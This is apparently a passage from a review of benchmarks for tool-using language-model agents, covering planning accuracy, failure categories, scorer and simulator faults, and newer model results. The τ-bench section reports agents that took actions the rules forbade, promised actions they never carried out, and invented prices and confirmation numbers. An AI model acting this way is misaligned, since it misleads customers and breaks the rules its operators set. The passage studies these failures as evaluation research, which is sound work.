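On average, ReAct did best (54.3%), followed by chain of thought (51.4%), tree of thought (46.9%), direct planning (44.9%) and RAP (41.2%). But the ReAct prompt contained four solved examples, the chain-of-thought prompt two and the direct prompt none, so the examples may account for some of the difference. Elaborate search helped little even with the best model, Gemini, which solved 171 tasks with tree of thought (about 24 model calls per task) and 169 with chain of thought (one call per task).

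Accuracy fell sharply beyond two steps with every method. Gemini was almost perfect on single-step tasks but got only about 53% to 61% of four-step plans right, depending on the method. A constant error rate per step can't explain the drop, because even a model that got 95% of steps right would get 81% of four-step plans right. Either the steps are harder in longer plans, or longer plans give a model more ways to differ from the reference without being wrong.

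### Where the plans first went wrong

Chen and colleagues also located the first failure in each of the 8,523 plans that didn't match the reference. Their program compares the two plans position by position, checking the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the dependencies, and stops at the first difference. It compares the plans' lengths only if all the shared positions match.

| First failure | Share | What the program found |
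|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | 48.8% | A different tool in the same position |
| Parameter binding | 35.8% | The right tool with different inputs, outputs or dependencies |
| Structure | 15.4% | Extra or missing steps at the end, or an unreadable plan |

These categories don't exactly match the ones used for the warehouse plan. If a model leaves out the first step, the tool for the second step moves into first position, and the program records the error as a wrong tool. The 48.8% therefore includes some wrong decompositions.

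Wrong references are also hard to count from these figures. An input that comes from an earlier step contains a marker naming that step, and the program checks inputs before dependencies, so it would count most wrong references as parameter errors. Dependency errors account for at most 2% of first failures with any method, but this does not show that references are easy to get right.

Some apparent parameter errors were formatting problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 57.9% with direct planning to 36.1% with chain of thought, and the number of tasks that first failed on a parameter rose from 32 to 114. A setting that forces the output into valid JSON, a standard data format, raised chain-of-thought accuracy to 62.2%. The model could evidently plan these tasks but had trouble writing a strictly formatted plan after reasoning freely.

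The shares in the table are also weighted towards weak models because those models failed most often. Of Gemini's 335 failures across the five methods, 49% were errors in tool choice, 45% were parameter errors, and only about 6% were structural errors. Better models seem to write plans of the right length and form but still confuse similar tools and inputs.

### One reference plan per task

DisasterBench has one reference plan for each task. Chen and colleagues say that experts verified this one-to-one match, and that the order of steps matters because later steps use earlier results.

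This is true of chains but not of branches. In one of the solved examples, a plan restores an image, then counts the people and detects objects in it. The last two steps could come in either order, but only one order would match the reference. Since 32 of the 233 tasks have branches, this problem can affect at most about 14% of all tasks.

Alternative tools could matter more, because a different tool might do the job equally well, but nobody can test this without tools that run. The parameter errors hint that something besides planning skill limits the scores. For Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3.5-27B, between 21 and 38 tasks first failed on a parameter, whichever method the model used. If these are mostly the same tasks, the references or the task descriptions may be at fault. Comparing the models' answers task by task would settle this.

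It therefore makes sense to read 73.4% as a lower limit on how often Gemini's plans were acceptable as written, but not on how often they would work when run, because a real tool can fail or return a wrong result.

### Successful runs that break the rules

Outcome success can also be too generous, especially when an agent has to follow a procedure. In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer under written rules, and the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models four times on each task. They then had GPT-5 judge whether each run met six conditions:

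- The agent's actions followed the rules.
- It described the rules correctly.
- It did what it said it would do.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

The last two columns of the table count a run as successful only if it also met all six.

| Model and domain | One run | At least one of four | All four | One run, conditions met | All four, conditions met |
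|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 92% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61% | 83% | 31% | 27% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68% | 84% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 74% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 62% | 28% | 30% | 6% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 62% | 18% | 9% | 2% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes and 78% of Mistral's airline successes broke at least one condition. In retail, Mistral ranks above Kimi on ordinary success but below it when success also requires meeting the conditions.

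The columns for all four runs show that errors cluster by task. GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs on 58% of retail tasks. If its runs had failed independently, with the same probability on every task, it would have done so on only 39%.

Some of the violations are false statements to the customer rather than faulty tool calls. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action and never made the call, and sometimes took an action that the rules forbade. Mistral invented prices and confirmation numbers, which misleads the customer without changing the database. The researchers examined all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and found that forbidden actions and mismatches between words and actions made up 54% of GPT-5's violations, 39% of Mistral's and 33% of Kimi's. Most of the others were false statements about rules or data.

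The manual check confirmed 94% to 95% of the flagged cases, so the problem is real. But it covered only cases the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. Under the conditions, a slightly wrong statement about a refund rule counts as much as a forbidden refund, so the share of successes a company would have to reject is probably lower than these figures suggest.

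### Faulty references, scorers and simulators

Some recorded errors come from the benchmark rather than the model being tested. Running a reference plan can catch some of its mistakes, but not all. For NESTFUL's 446 Python tasks, a language model wrote both the question and the reference calls, and the result of running those calls became the correct answer. If the calls didn't answer the question, running them again would give the same wrong answer. The maths problems are less vulnerable to this because their answers existed beforehand, and Basu and colleagues dropped any problem whose calls didn't reproduce its answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written policies, also traces errors common to the methods used to write and check references.

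A scoring program can reject a correct call over its format. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) describes tests based on BFCL, the Berkeley leaderboard, in which the scorer expected the label "name" before a function's name and rejected "function", even if the rest of the call was right. A prompt that prescribed the expected format raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.0% to 62.3%. When the scorer accepted equivalent labels, the same prompt lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, so at least 71% of the model's original answers were right, although the strict scorer had accepted only 42%. These figures come from a local version of the scorer and 300 tasks, so they don't show how much the official ranking would change.

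*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a similar fault in BFCL. The reference answers put each value inside a list of acceptable alternatives. When the right value is itself a list of lists, the scorer reads it as a set of alternatives and rejects an answer identical to it. *Switchcraft* also corrects wrong functions and values in the reference calls of ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversation turns.

Reviewers for *Forethought* (2026) spent about 89 hours on runs scored as failures and found that BFCL's multi-turn scoring had penalised some correct ones. Some of these correct runs had reached the right state by a different route from the reference solution, or included necessary setup that it left out. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts changed, and the reviewers may not have been independent of the people building the system under test.

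Figures for wrong arguments deserve extra caution. In an audit for *PluginEval* (2026), three people checked an automatic judge's explanations of errors. They agreed with all its verdicts on missed and unneeded calls, but with only 88% to 93% of its verdicts on arguments. Judging an argument is harder than checking whether a call happened, because an argument can be right in more than one form.

Simulated tools and users can make scores too low or too high. FuncBenchGen's error rates may be too high because its functions never return an error message for a wrong input. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't carry out the action. Cao and colleagues found that this produced some accidental successes.

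*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring such distortions directly by having people read the complete record of a questionable run, decide whether the user got what they wanted, and compare their decision with the official verdict. The audit covers BFCL, τ²-Bench, and two benchmarks built on Model Context Protocol servers, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas.

### Results for newer models

Public rankings of tool use lag behind the leading models of late 2026. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, which tracks the Berkeley leaderboard, listed 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5, and the top score dated from April.

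That score is a weighted average across categories, not the share of tasks the model got right. Tasks such as searching the web and using a memory count for 40% and multi-turn conversations for 30%. The other three categories, two sets of simpler calls and a test of declining unsuitable tools, count for 10% each. A model could therefore be almost perfect on single calls and still have a mediocre total.

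GPT-5.4 succeeded in at most 51% of Rezaeian and colleagues' airline and retail runs on τ³-bench, which the company Sierra released in March 2026. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the older GPT-5 scored 60% on the airline part of τ-bench and 79% on the retail part. The benchmark versions and test setups differ, so these scores don't show that the newer model is worse. Consistency is still a problem for newer models. *The Last Mile to the Real World* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four trials on only half of τ²-Bench's airline tasks.

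Jin and colleagues also report some of the few results for late-2026 models that use tools through a Model Context Protocol server. They wrote 46 tasks, such as publishing web pages and reading invoices, for a platform they built. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, running in their makers' coding tools, each completed 9 tasks without the platform. With it, Claude completed 39 and GPT completed 35.

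The large gain is weak evidence about planning, because the tasks match what the platform can do and the models may have lacked suitable tools without it. The platform's tools also contain their own language models, which interpret requests and fill in arguments, so the agent has less to get wrong. Even so, Claude left 7 tasks unfinished and GPT left 11.

The fairest comparisons between older and newer models use the same tasks, tools and scoring. On DisasterBench, Qwen3.5-9B's best result was 65.7%, against 28.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of about the same size. Small models have become much better at writing short plans. Unreadable output has also become rare there, accounting for no more than 0.2% of first failures with any method, even though some of the models tested had only 3 billion parameters.

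Confusion between similar tools has been more persistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model on DisasterBench, first went wrong by choosing a different tool from the reference in 12% to 17% of tasks, depending on the method. In another 11% to 14%, it chose the expected tool but gave it different inputs or outputs. Some of these choices may have been acceptable, but the model did much worse on four-step plans than on one-step plans, which suggests that longer plans are still difficult.
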